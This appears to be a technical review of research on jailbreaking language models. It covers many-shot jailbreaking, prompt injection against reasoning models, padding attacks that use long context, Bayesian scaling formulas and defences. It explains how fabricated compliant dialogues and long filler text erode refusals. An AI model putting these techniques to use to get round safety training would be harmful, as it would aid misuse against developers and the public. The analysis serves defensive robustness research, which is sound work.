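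The attacker model also changed between the two Fable tests, so the rise may reflect a better attacker as well as a weaker target. Franco argues that a better attacker would have raised all the rates by about the same factor, but persuasion rose eighteenfold and tree search less than twofold. This argument is not decisive, because a single rewording depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a search can recover from a poor first try. However, the ASR of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a better attacker can't explain. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show how much of the change came from the model.

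Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate however many of the five judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, and better when three or more had to agree. The models' weak points also differed. Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of phishing and ransomware requests, while the two Fable models almost never did. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation.

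### Training the defender against stronger attacks

Defenders can spend more computation too. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the effects of computation spent on attack and on defence. They mostly used language models that they had trained as classifiers, for example to recognise spam. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, whether or not the models had been through adversarial training.

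Adversarial training still helped considerably. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the computation needed to train the target from scratch succeeded about 50% of the time against ordinary Pythia models. A small amount of adversarial training reduced this to under 10%.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender uses more compute for training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of that relation was below 1 for every model size, so when the defender doubled their training compute, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling their own. With a slope of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the defender's compute would only double the compute the attacker needs.

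The slope doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. A developer runs adversarial training once, while the attack in these tests starts again on each input. For a given amount of defence compute, larger models also took more compute to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. Without adversarial training, size was not a reliable defence, and some larger models were easier to attack than smaller ones. The training placed the added text at the end of the prompt, and no model kept much of its protection when attackers put the text at the start instead.

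### Giving the model more time to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can let it write more of them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied both the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort for two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer.

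When the defending model did more reasoning, the same attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. In some settings the rate rose before it fell, possibly because a model needs a certain amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

More reasoning didn't reliably stop the model from answering harmful requests. The attacker often found a wording that left it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Extra reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't clarify a rule that the developer has left vague. Zaremba and colleagues also describe an attack meant to make the model think less, so the attacker may be able to reduce the defender's computing effort.

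*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in 12 open models. The researchers set each model's reasoning length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by forcing it to stop or continue. As QwQ-32B's reasoning length increased over that range, the attack success rate of prompt injection fell from about 65% to 25%. The researchers credit much of this gain to prompts that explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions in the data. On harmful requests, Qwen3-8B failed about 30% of the time at every length.

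*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that such differences arise because reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. Models that are already robust would therefore gain the most from extra reasoning, which would supplement adversarial training but not replace it.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues counted harmful text in the reasoning as a failure, even if the final answer was harmless. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, the failure rate under prompt injection rose from about 10% with 100 tokens of reasoning to more than 80% with 16,000. Some of that rise follows from the definition. Adding text doesn't remove a harmful passage that is already there, so the chance of at least one can't fall as the reasoning gets longer, just as ASR@N can't fall with more attempts. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being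 harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Whether this matters depends on who or what uses the reasoning. If the model reveals a secret password while thinking, anyone who can read the reasoning has it, even if the final answer omits it. An injected instruction does no such damage if the model rejects it. But hiding the reasoning from users is not always enough, because some models use software tools while they reason and can act on an injected instruction before they finish reasoning.

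## Number of examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, the model will usually translate it without being told to. In-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) note in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that it also improves summaries, arithmetic and reasoning.

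Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to get around safety training. The attacker writes a fictitious conversation in which an assistant complies with a series of harmful requests, adds the real request at the end, and sends the whole conversation as a single prompt. The attacker needs no feedback from the target. Each fictitious exchange is a shot, and the number of shots is the measure of adversarial pressure.

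### From 5 examples to 256

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured how the attack's success rate changes over hundreds of shots. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256, on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent and deceitful content. The success rate showed no sign of levelling off in prompts of about 70,000 tokens. In a separate test of yes/no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers.

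The number of shots needed varies a lot between models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten shots raised the attack's success rate on Vicuna, an open chat model, from 1% to 87%. In the paper's own test, the original form of the attack, which uses plain harmful questions and answers, never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

But harmful examples can still affect recent models. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested seven models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Attacks succeeded more often on all seven as the number of harmful examples increased.

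Because a success rate reveals little while failures are rare, Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of a given harmful reply, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Lower values mean that the reply is more likely. Averaged over requests, this followed a power law with an added constant:

negative log-likelihood = Cn^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the height of the curve, α is the exponent, and K is the level the curve approaches as n grows. The same kind of law held when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the jailbreak uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may find it hard to remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned faster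 from examples and so needed fewer shots to fail.

### Smooth on one scale, sudden on another

The same data can look smooth when plotted as a log-likelihood and sudden when plotted as a success rate. Suppose the negative log-likelihood is 20 with one shot, the exponent is 0.5 and K is zero.

| Shots | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
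| Probability of the harmful reply | practically 0 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% | 29% | 54% |

The first row halves at every step, while the second stays near zero for the first three columns and then climbs. A tester who sampled 50 replies at each setting would probably see no failures with 16 shots and several with 64, and might conclude that the model's resistance had suddenly broken down in between.

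The way the tester obtains replies can sharpen the jump. If the tester always takes the model's most likely answer to a yes/no question, the failure rate on that question is zero until the harmful answer's probability passes 50%, and 100% after that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score z changes smoothly but the test counts a success only when z exceeds a cut-off τ, so even a steady rise in z produces a step.

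*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about model size instead of shots. It responds to reports of emergent abilities, which Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* defines as abilities that large language models have and small ones lack. It argues that many of the reported jumps came from the metric. Suppose a test counts a five-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. As the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 8% to 17%, 33% and 59%.

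Critics reply that a smoother metric may measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the predicted probabilities. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in the first option scores about 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. The paper also finds a tipping point in training that remains under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also points to tasks where the jumps persist, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English.

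The debate has ended with each side partly right. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps, but other jumps also appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations.

For many-shot jailbreaking, a sudden rise in the success rate is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The rise can still matter a great deal, because harm depends on the replies the model gives. A harmful reply that becomes a thousand times more likely, going from one in a billion to one in a million, will still almost never appear. A rise from 8% to 29% is much smaller on the log scale but far more dangerous. Log-likelihood is more useful for early warning, since it can show a trend while the success rate is still zero.

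### Examples as evidence

One explanation for these curves is that the model in effect infers what kind of text it is continuing. Without examples, the prompt looks like a conversation with a careful assistant. Each harmful exchange added to the prompt fits better with an assistant that answers anything, so it shifts the inference towards that kind of conversation.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the amount by which each example raises the probability that the assistant is harmful. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each example is twice as likely to come from a harmful assistant as from a careful one, each example doubles the odds. They are about even after 10 examples and about 1,000 to 1 after 20. The probability rises from 3% after 5 examples to 97% after 15, although each example adds the same amount, 0.69, to the log-odds.

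Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula for the probability of the next harmful example. With two possible behaviours, it is equivalent to

p = wP⁺ + (1 − w)P⁻, where w/(1 − w) = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn).

P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of such an example under the harmful and careful behaviours. The priors ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the weights of the two behaviours before any examples, and w is the weight of the harmful one after n examples. K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example (unrelated to the K in the power law). In the doubling example, K is 1. If K were 0.1, it would take 100 examples for the odds to become even.

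Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data and fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve. The Bayesian formula best predicted the rest. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, it did about as well as a power law or a logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it. The tests of models that handle images and text provide separate support. Attacks in those tests succeeded more often when a larger share of the examples was harmful, as expected if harmless examples count as evidence against harmful behavior.

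### Predicting the crossing point

In the simplest Bayesian account, every example adds the same amount to the log-odds. Real models appear to gain less from later examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this and add a second kind of pressure, steering, in which someone with access to the model's internals pushes its internal activity in a chosen direction. Their formula is

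log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of examples |
| b | Log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour with no examples and no steering |
| γ | How strongly the examples count as evidence |
| α | How quickly extra examples lose value, between 0 and 1 |
| m | Strength of steering, positive if it favours the behaviour |
| a | How far one unit of steering moves the log-odds |

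(These a and b are not the constants of the power laws in earlier sections.) Every example counts equally when α is 0, but when α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice as much evidence.

The crossing point N* is the number of examples at which the log-odds reach zero, so that the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose b is −6, γ is 0.75, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. With 16 examples, γN^(1−α) is 0.75 × 4, or 3, so the log-odds are −3 and the probability is about 5%. The crossing point is (6/0.75)², or 64 examples. In the last row of the table, the starting log-odds rise to −4.5 and everything else stays the same.

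| Examples | 0 | 5 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure with b = −6 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 50% | 99.8% |
| Failure with b = −4.5 | 1% | 6% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 99.9% |

With no examples, the two cases differ by less than one percentage point, which a small test could easily miss, but the crossing point N* falls from 64 to 36. An attacker might cause such a shift by combining the examples with another jailbreak, which Anil and colleagues found could reduce the number of examples needed. Steering can also cause it, for instance with a at 1.5 and m at 1. A developer who steered equally far in the other direction would raise N* to 100.

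Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples. They used five sets of 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given statement, such as one typical of a psychopath or narcissist. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for behaviour and 0.97 for N*. The results for behaviour were similar on a Qwen and a Gemma model, but the correlation for N* on Qwen was only 0.91. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model crossed after just a few examples.

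These high correlations don't show that tests with few examples can predict results with more. The data were held out by steering strength, so the fit had already used results for every number of examples. The questions also required only a yes or no, which is much simpler than a full harmful answer. A separate test with three possible labels gave a correlation of 0.96, but it still involved one-word replies. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, so it can't predict when a particular prompt will succeed.

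The formula also disagrees with the power law of Anil and colleagues once failures are common. In the first row of the table above, going from 16 to 64 examples divides the negative log-likelihood by about 4, and going from 64 to 256 divides it by about 280. A power law without an added constant would divide it by the same number both times. The two formulas may fit equally well with few examples, so data from prompts with many examples would best distinguish them.

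### When more examples stop helping

As long as γ is positive, the success rate predicted by the Bayesian formula can only rise with the number of examples, but measured success sometimes levels off or falls. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) tested several open models with up to 128 examples. It tried each request three times with different examples and counted the attack as successful if a judge model flagged any of the replies.

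| Shots | 0 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 1% | 3% | 16% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 26% | 27% | 30% | 38% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 0% | 3% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 33% | 44% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| GLM-4 9B, AdvBench | 1% | 34% | 34% | 32% | 36% | 33% |

On GLM-4 9B, nearly all of the increase in success came from the first eight shots. On Llama 3.1 8B, success peaked at 64 shots. The drop after that on AdvBench was only 16 of 520 requests, which could be chance. But when Ma and colleagues tested a strengthened version of the attack on the same requests, its success fell from 74% at 64 shots to 58% at 128, far too large a drop to be chance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, also found a peak at 64 shots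 on Llama 3.1 8B. On the other three models they tested, success kept rising up to 256 shots.

(HarmBench starts much higher than AdvBench because a quarter of its requests concern copyright, and most models simply comply with those.)

Ma and colleagues suggest two explanations for the dip. Models with about 8 billion parameters can accept long prompts but may not retain their contents as well as larger models do. Alternatively, the developers may have trained these models to resist many-shot jailbreaking at particular numbers of examples. Meta did give Llama 3.1 8B safety training aimed at long contexts. Replacing most of the examples with harmless text of the same length would help separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of the examples.

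The researchers also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, from each example in the prompt to earlier ones. This attention levelled off at about 24 examples, which may help explain why later examples add less. It doesn't explain the peak, since success on Llama 3.1 8B kept rising until 64 examples.

Arora and colleagues saw many models deteriorate near the end of their context window, the longest text a model can take in. They excluded the last tenth of the window before fitting their curves. That makes sense for a study of learning, but it means their good fits don't rule out a dip in very long prompts.

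The way success is judged can affect whether the success rate rises or falls as shots are added. On AdvBench, the success rate on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 9% to 11% between 32 and 128 shots according to the judge model. When Ma and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, the rate fell from 46% to 35%. Qwen often gave harmless replies that were only loosely related to the request, and the second method counted them as jailbreaks.

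A dip offers little protection in any case, because an attacker who may use 128 examples can use 64.

### Defences that shift or flatten the curve

A defence can lower the log-odds at which the curve starts (b), or it can reduce the effect of each example (γ). In the worked example, lowering b from −6 to −9 moves the crossing point from 64 to 144 examples, but an attack with 256 examples still succeeds 95% of the time. Cutting γ to a tenth instead moves the crossing point to 6,400, and an attack with 256 examples succeeds less than 1% of the time. According to the formula, however, the attack still works eventually unless γ falls to zero.

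Anil and colleagues found that supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning both made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt had no examples, but neither reduced the exponent of the power law. The same was true when they trained models on harmless responses to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found a similar pattern. The prior for harmful behaviour was lower afterwards, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back.

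A shift may be enough if prompts can't be very long. Doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many shots if the power-law exponent is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if it is 0.25. However, an attacker can undo part of the shift by adding another jailbreak.

Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the curve. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer. Some of the attacks used the standard markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Others used imitations, as an attacker would have to do if the company removed the real markers from incoming text. The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate before and after this training, when the attacks used the standard markers.

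| Test set | 0 shots, before | 4 shots, before | Most shots, before | Most shots, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5% | 4% | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6% | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1% | 3% | 21% | 4% |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% | 0% |

(The largest number of shots was 28 for set 3 and 48 for the others.)

With imitation markers, even the original model gave almost no inappropriate replies to harmful requests, though it still insulted the user in 73% of cases. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model failed to understand the imitation markers. If so, removing the real markers would give less protection to a more capable model.

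On three of the four test sets, the extra training flattened the log-likelihood curve rather than only shifting it, so the trained model became no more likely to give the harmful reply as examples were added. On set 1, the likelihood still rose, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the model would begin to fail at around 256 examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the difference from Anil and colleagues' result to the imitation markers in their training data. Without the markers, the protection did not extend beyond the kinds of attack used in training. The range of shots may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 49 shots for harmful requests and up to 65 for insults, so their longest tests were within the training range. Image classifiers can fail abruptly just outside the range of changes used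 in their training, and nobody has ruled out a similar failure here. Testing the projected failure at 256 shots would require about 32,000 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's limit as 8,192 tokens, but Ma and colleagues list it as 128,000, so a longer test should be possible.

The extra training had few downsides. The model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before and refused fewer harmless requests. In long ordinary conversations, though, two AI judges preferred the original model's replies.

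Chen and colleagues propose a defence that needs no training. The company adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's whole prompt. Without it, success on Llama 3.1 8B reached 63.5%, and with it the rate stayed at about 4% or less from 32 to 256 shots. The results were similar on three other models. (The paper gives 63.5% as the result for 32 shots in one place and for 64 in another, so the size of the reduction at each number of shots is uncertain.)

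The attack succeeded less often when the refusal example came later in the prompt. In a test on HarmBench, the success rate was 58% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. Anil and colleagues had found a similar contrast on Claude 2.0 with 205 shots. Refusals placed before the prompt lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while warnings placed both before and after it lowered the rate to 2%.

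Chen and colleagues explain their defence by comparing in-context learning to training. In two open models, they found that harmful examples gradually moved the internal representation of a fixed harmful request from the region typical of harmful prompts to that of harmless ones. They argue that the refusal example pushes it back. But these models process text from left to right, so an example placed after the request cannot change the request's representation, only what comes next. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to continue the pattern of the refusal it has just processed.

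The flat curve may also be partly due to the metric. If the log-odds rose from −8 to −5 between 32 and 256 shots, the success rate would go from 0.03% to 0.7% and look flat, even though the defence had shifted the curve a long way without stopping its rise. Measuring the log-likelihood of harmful replies on the two open models would show whether more examples still have an effect. The study also doesn't include attackers who know about the added refusal, since all four of its attacks predate the defence.

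Adding the example had small measured side effects. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 9.2% with the example and 9.0% without it. Another defence, which retrains the model, raised that figure to 28%.

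## Length of the context

A prompt with hundreds of harmful examples is also very long, and length itself might weaken a model's safety training. A tester can check this by filling the same space with different kinds of text, including harmless text.

### The same length with different contents

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six Llama and Qwen models from 2024 on 50 clearly harmful requests, each placed after added text, at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. Most of the prompts also began with a jailbreak instruction. On Llama 3.1 70B, that instruction alone succeeded on about 3% of requests.

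One experiment used three sets of harmful exchanges to separate the effect of context length from that of the number of examples. The sets contained 128 long exchanges, 512 medium ones and 2,048 short ones, and each filled 128,000 tokens. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3.1 70B as the prompt grew.

| Exchanges in the full set | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
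|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6% | 2% | 88% |
| 512 | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| 2,048 | 68% | 23% | 80% |

At the full length, the three sets did about equally well despite a sixteenfold difference in the number of examples, so Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters more. At 8,000 tokens, however, the short exchanges worked far better than the others. With 128 examples, the ASR was 68% in 8,000 tokens, 4% in 32,000 and 88% in 128,000, so neither length nor the number of examples alone predicts the ASR.

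The kind of text mattered too. These are the results for the same model and jailbreak instruction with other contents.

| Added text | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges (set of 512) | 2% | 85% |
| Harmless exchanges | 45% | 33% |
| Essays | 91% | 15% |
| Meaningless text | 56% | 95% |

Adding 8,000 tokens of ordinary essays to the prompt raised the attack success rate (ASR) from about 3% to 91%, while harmful exchanges of the same length had no effect. Safety training may explain the difference, since it can teach a model to refuse when the prompt is full of harmful examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful exchanges worked better than harmless ones before post-training and worse afterwards.

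Kim and colleagues describe three phases: an early weak point, a decline, and a rebound near the maximum length. The jailbreak instruction may account for part of this pattern, because a longer prompt also puts that instruction further from the request. With an ordinary instruction and harmful examples, only the rebound remained, and not in every model. On Qwen2.5 7B, the ASR was 2% at 32,000 tokens, 10% at 64,000 and 92% at 128,000. On Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 4% at 64,000 tokens to 78% at 128,000. It reached 22% on Qwen2.5 14B and 4% on Qwen2.5 72B, and stayed at zero on the two smaller Llama models. Because 128,000 tokens was also about the most these models could accept, this test leaves unclear whether the length itself or closeness to the limit caused the two sharp rises.

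### Not refusing and completing the task

The judge in those tests mainly had to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. But a model can accept a harmful request and then give a useless answer, which is more likely when the prompt is very long. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures acceptance and completion of the harmful task separately. Its non-refusal rate is the share of replies that don't open with a standard refusal phrase, and its attack success rate (ASR) is the share that a trained classifier judges to have carried out the task.

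They combined 80 harmful requests with harmless text on the same topic, without any jailbreak instruction.

| Model | ASR at the start | ASR with long harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

On Mistral 7B, the non-refusal rate kept rising as the text grew longer, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell slightly. Shah and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of competence. The ASR is the chance that the model doesn't refuse multiplied by the chance that it then completes the task competently, so it can rise and then fall even while the non-refusal rate keeps rising.

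| Length | Doesn't refuse | Completes the task if it doesn't refuse | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Medium | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Long | 80% | 20% | 16% |

From the short to the medium setting, the chance of not refusing grows fivefold while competence falls by less than a quarter, so success rises. From medium to long, success falls because competence drops by more than two thirds, which outweighs the further drop in refusals. The model is no safer at the long setting in any useful sense, because success would rise to 56% if its developer improved its handling of long texts and competence returned to 70%.

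Filler on the same topic as the request raised the attack success rate (ASR) much more than unrelated web-page code of the same length. In a test with 20,000 tokens, the ASR was highest when the request came before the harmless text. On Llama 3.1 8B, both the ASR and the non-refusal rate fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. On Qwen2.5 7B, placing the request in the middle gave the highest non-refusal rate but the lowest ASR, probably because the model often overlooked the request.

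### Longer text or more attempts

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can make many short attempts or a few long ones. Shah and colleagues compared these options by counting the tokens the target model processes. A request takes about 100 tokens, so a budget of B tokens allows about B/(100 + L) attempts with L tokens of added text each. The best length for the added text was about 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000, and about 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000.

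| Budget (tokens) | Attempts without added text | Attempts at the best length |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

By this calculation, five long attempts are more likely to succeed than 500 short ones. Shah and colleagues estimated each request's chance of success from 100 runs and applied the formula for independent attempts, rather than running all 500. A request with a true chance of 0.5% has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 runs, in which case its estimated chance is zero for any number of attempts. In 500 real attempts, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The method therefore underestimates the chance of success more for many short attempts than for a few long ones.

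Two omissions also affect the comparison, in opposite directions. The budget doesn't count the work of producing the harmless text, though an attacker can reuse that text. It also doesn't count the model's replies, which would add proportionally more to a short attempt. The result is good evidence that added length can be worth the budget it uses, but the best lengths are uncertain.

### Refusals can move either way

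Longer contexts don't always make models refuse less. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, adding up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
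| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the length limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

(For Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens, the paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10%, but its results section says the rate halved, which would be about 40%.)

On DeepSeek-V3.1, the score on harmful tasks rose as the context grew to 50,000 tokens and later fell back to about where it started. This pattern resembles the invented example, but much of the fall came with a jump in refusals as well as a loss of competence. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused less often but could no longer complete even harmless tasks.

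A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and Grok 4 Fast also refused harmless tasks. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than with 200,000, but it performed even worse.

Padding placed before the task reduced performance less than padding placed after it, but Shah and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded most often when the long text came after them. Both results can hold because long text between a request and the response can make a model both less likely to refuse and less able to do the task. The drop in refusals mattered more with 20,000 tokens of relevant text, while the loss of ability mattered more with much longer random padding.

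### Defences in the prompt and inside the model

Many companies put safety rules in a system prompt, which comes before the user's text. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested how well such rules work when a long text separates them from an attack. They inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a jailbreak aimed at Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model. Without any defence, the attack had these success rates.

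| Padding (tokens) | 0 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 55.2% | 47.5% | 49.4% | 54.1% | 64.1% |

In the paper's main results, this attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 56.0%, without padding. Success therefore fell with moderate padding and was highest with the longest padding.

With no padding in the context, two system prompts reduced the attack's success rate by about 21 and 43 percentage points. This protection shrank as the padding grew, until the attack succeeded more often with a system prompt than without one. Fading attention to the system prompt's rules could not fully explain this, because it would only return the success rate to its level without a system prompt.

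Defences applied inside the model stayed effective at every length. Some added small sets of trained weights, and others steered the model's internal activity. Both kinds act at every token, so padding can't separate them from the attack. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points for the main versions. The padding test used one small model and one type of jailbreak, and the attacker didn't adapt to the defences.

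Agents can also become less likely to follow rules in the prompt during ordinary work. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents eight formatting rules at the start of a harmless debugging session. Some required something, such as an incident number, and others banned something, such as bullet points. In sessions that also included about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length.

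Formatting rules are only a stand-in for security rules, such as never revealing a password. Security rules may hold up better because safety training often reinforces them. But a company that checks only whether required items are present could fail to notice when the model does something it was told not to do.

### Three proposed causes

One proposed cause is diluted attention. As a language model processes text, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If all tokens had equal weight, a 100-token safety instruction would get 10% of the total in a 1,000-token prompt and 0.1% in a 100,000-token prompt.

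The best evidence on context length comes from classifiers that screen text for harmful content. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them on inputs from about 250 to 32,000 words. As inputs grew longer, the share of harmful inputs detected fell from 76% to 25% when harmless text surrounded a harmful passage, and from 85% to 68% when copies of the harmful passage filled the whole input. Surrounding harmful text with harmless text therefore reduced detection much more than length alone did.

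In six classifiers examined more closely, diluting the input with other text cut attention to the harmful passage to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Strengthening that attention eightfold in selected parts of the network raised detection by only 6.4 percentage points, while removing the surrounding text raised it by 22.5 points. Weaker attention in those parts therefore explains only some of the loss. A classifier has a simpler job than a chat model, which has to decide whether to refuse and then write an answer.

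*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured something similar in small language models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same text and compared the resulting internal states. The difference between them shrank as the shared text grew longer, roughly following a power law with an exponent of 0.55 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Extra attention to an instruction made models follow it better but also repeat it in their answers. The measurements covered only about 2,000 tokens, and Xiang warns that attention weights alone are a poor guide to how much information a model retains.

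A second proposed cause is distance from the safety instruction. Longer padding both dilutes an instruction and moves it further away, so the test by Lowet and Kurzeja can't separate the effect of dilution from that of distance. A test can isolate distance by moving the instruction without changing the length of the prompt. In the many-shot tests, one added refusal example protected the model far better at the end of the prompt than at the start, although it made up the same share of the text in both positions.

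Distance can't explain all of Gamage's results, because the prohibitions that failed and the requirements that held were in the same document. The difference may arise because each reply that meets a requirement gives the model a new example to follow, while obeying a prohibition leaves no visible trace. The content of the intervening text also mattered. In two other models, replacing the tool descriptions with neutral ones of similar length removed 62 to 100% of the descriptions' effect.

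The third proposed cause is a lack of long examples in safety training. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that safety on short requests poorly predicted safety with long documents. Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 74.2% of requests presented alone and 13.4% of requests presented with documents averaging about 5,400 words. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counted the long version as safe only if the model responded safely both when the request came before the document and when it came after. If the two results were independent and length had no effect, the score would still fall to 55%. The documents were also about the same sensitive topics as the requests, so adding them changed more than the length.

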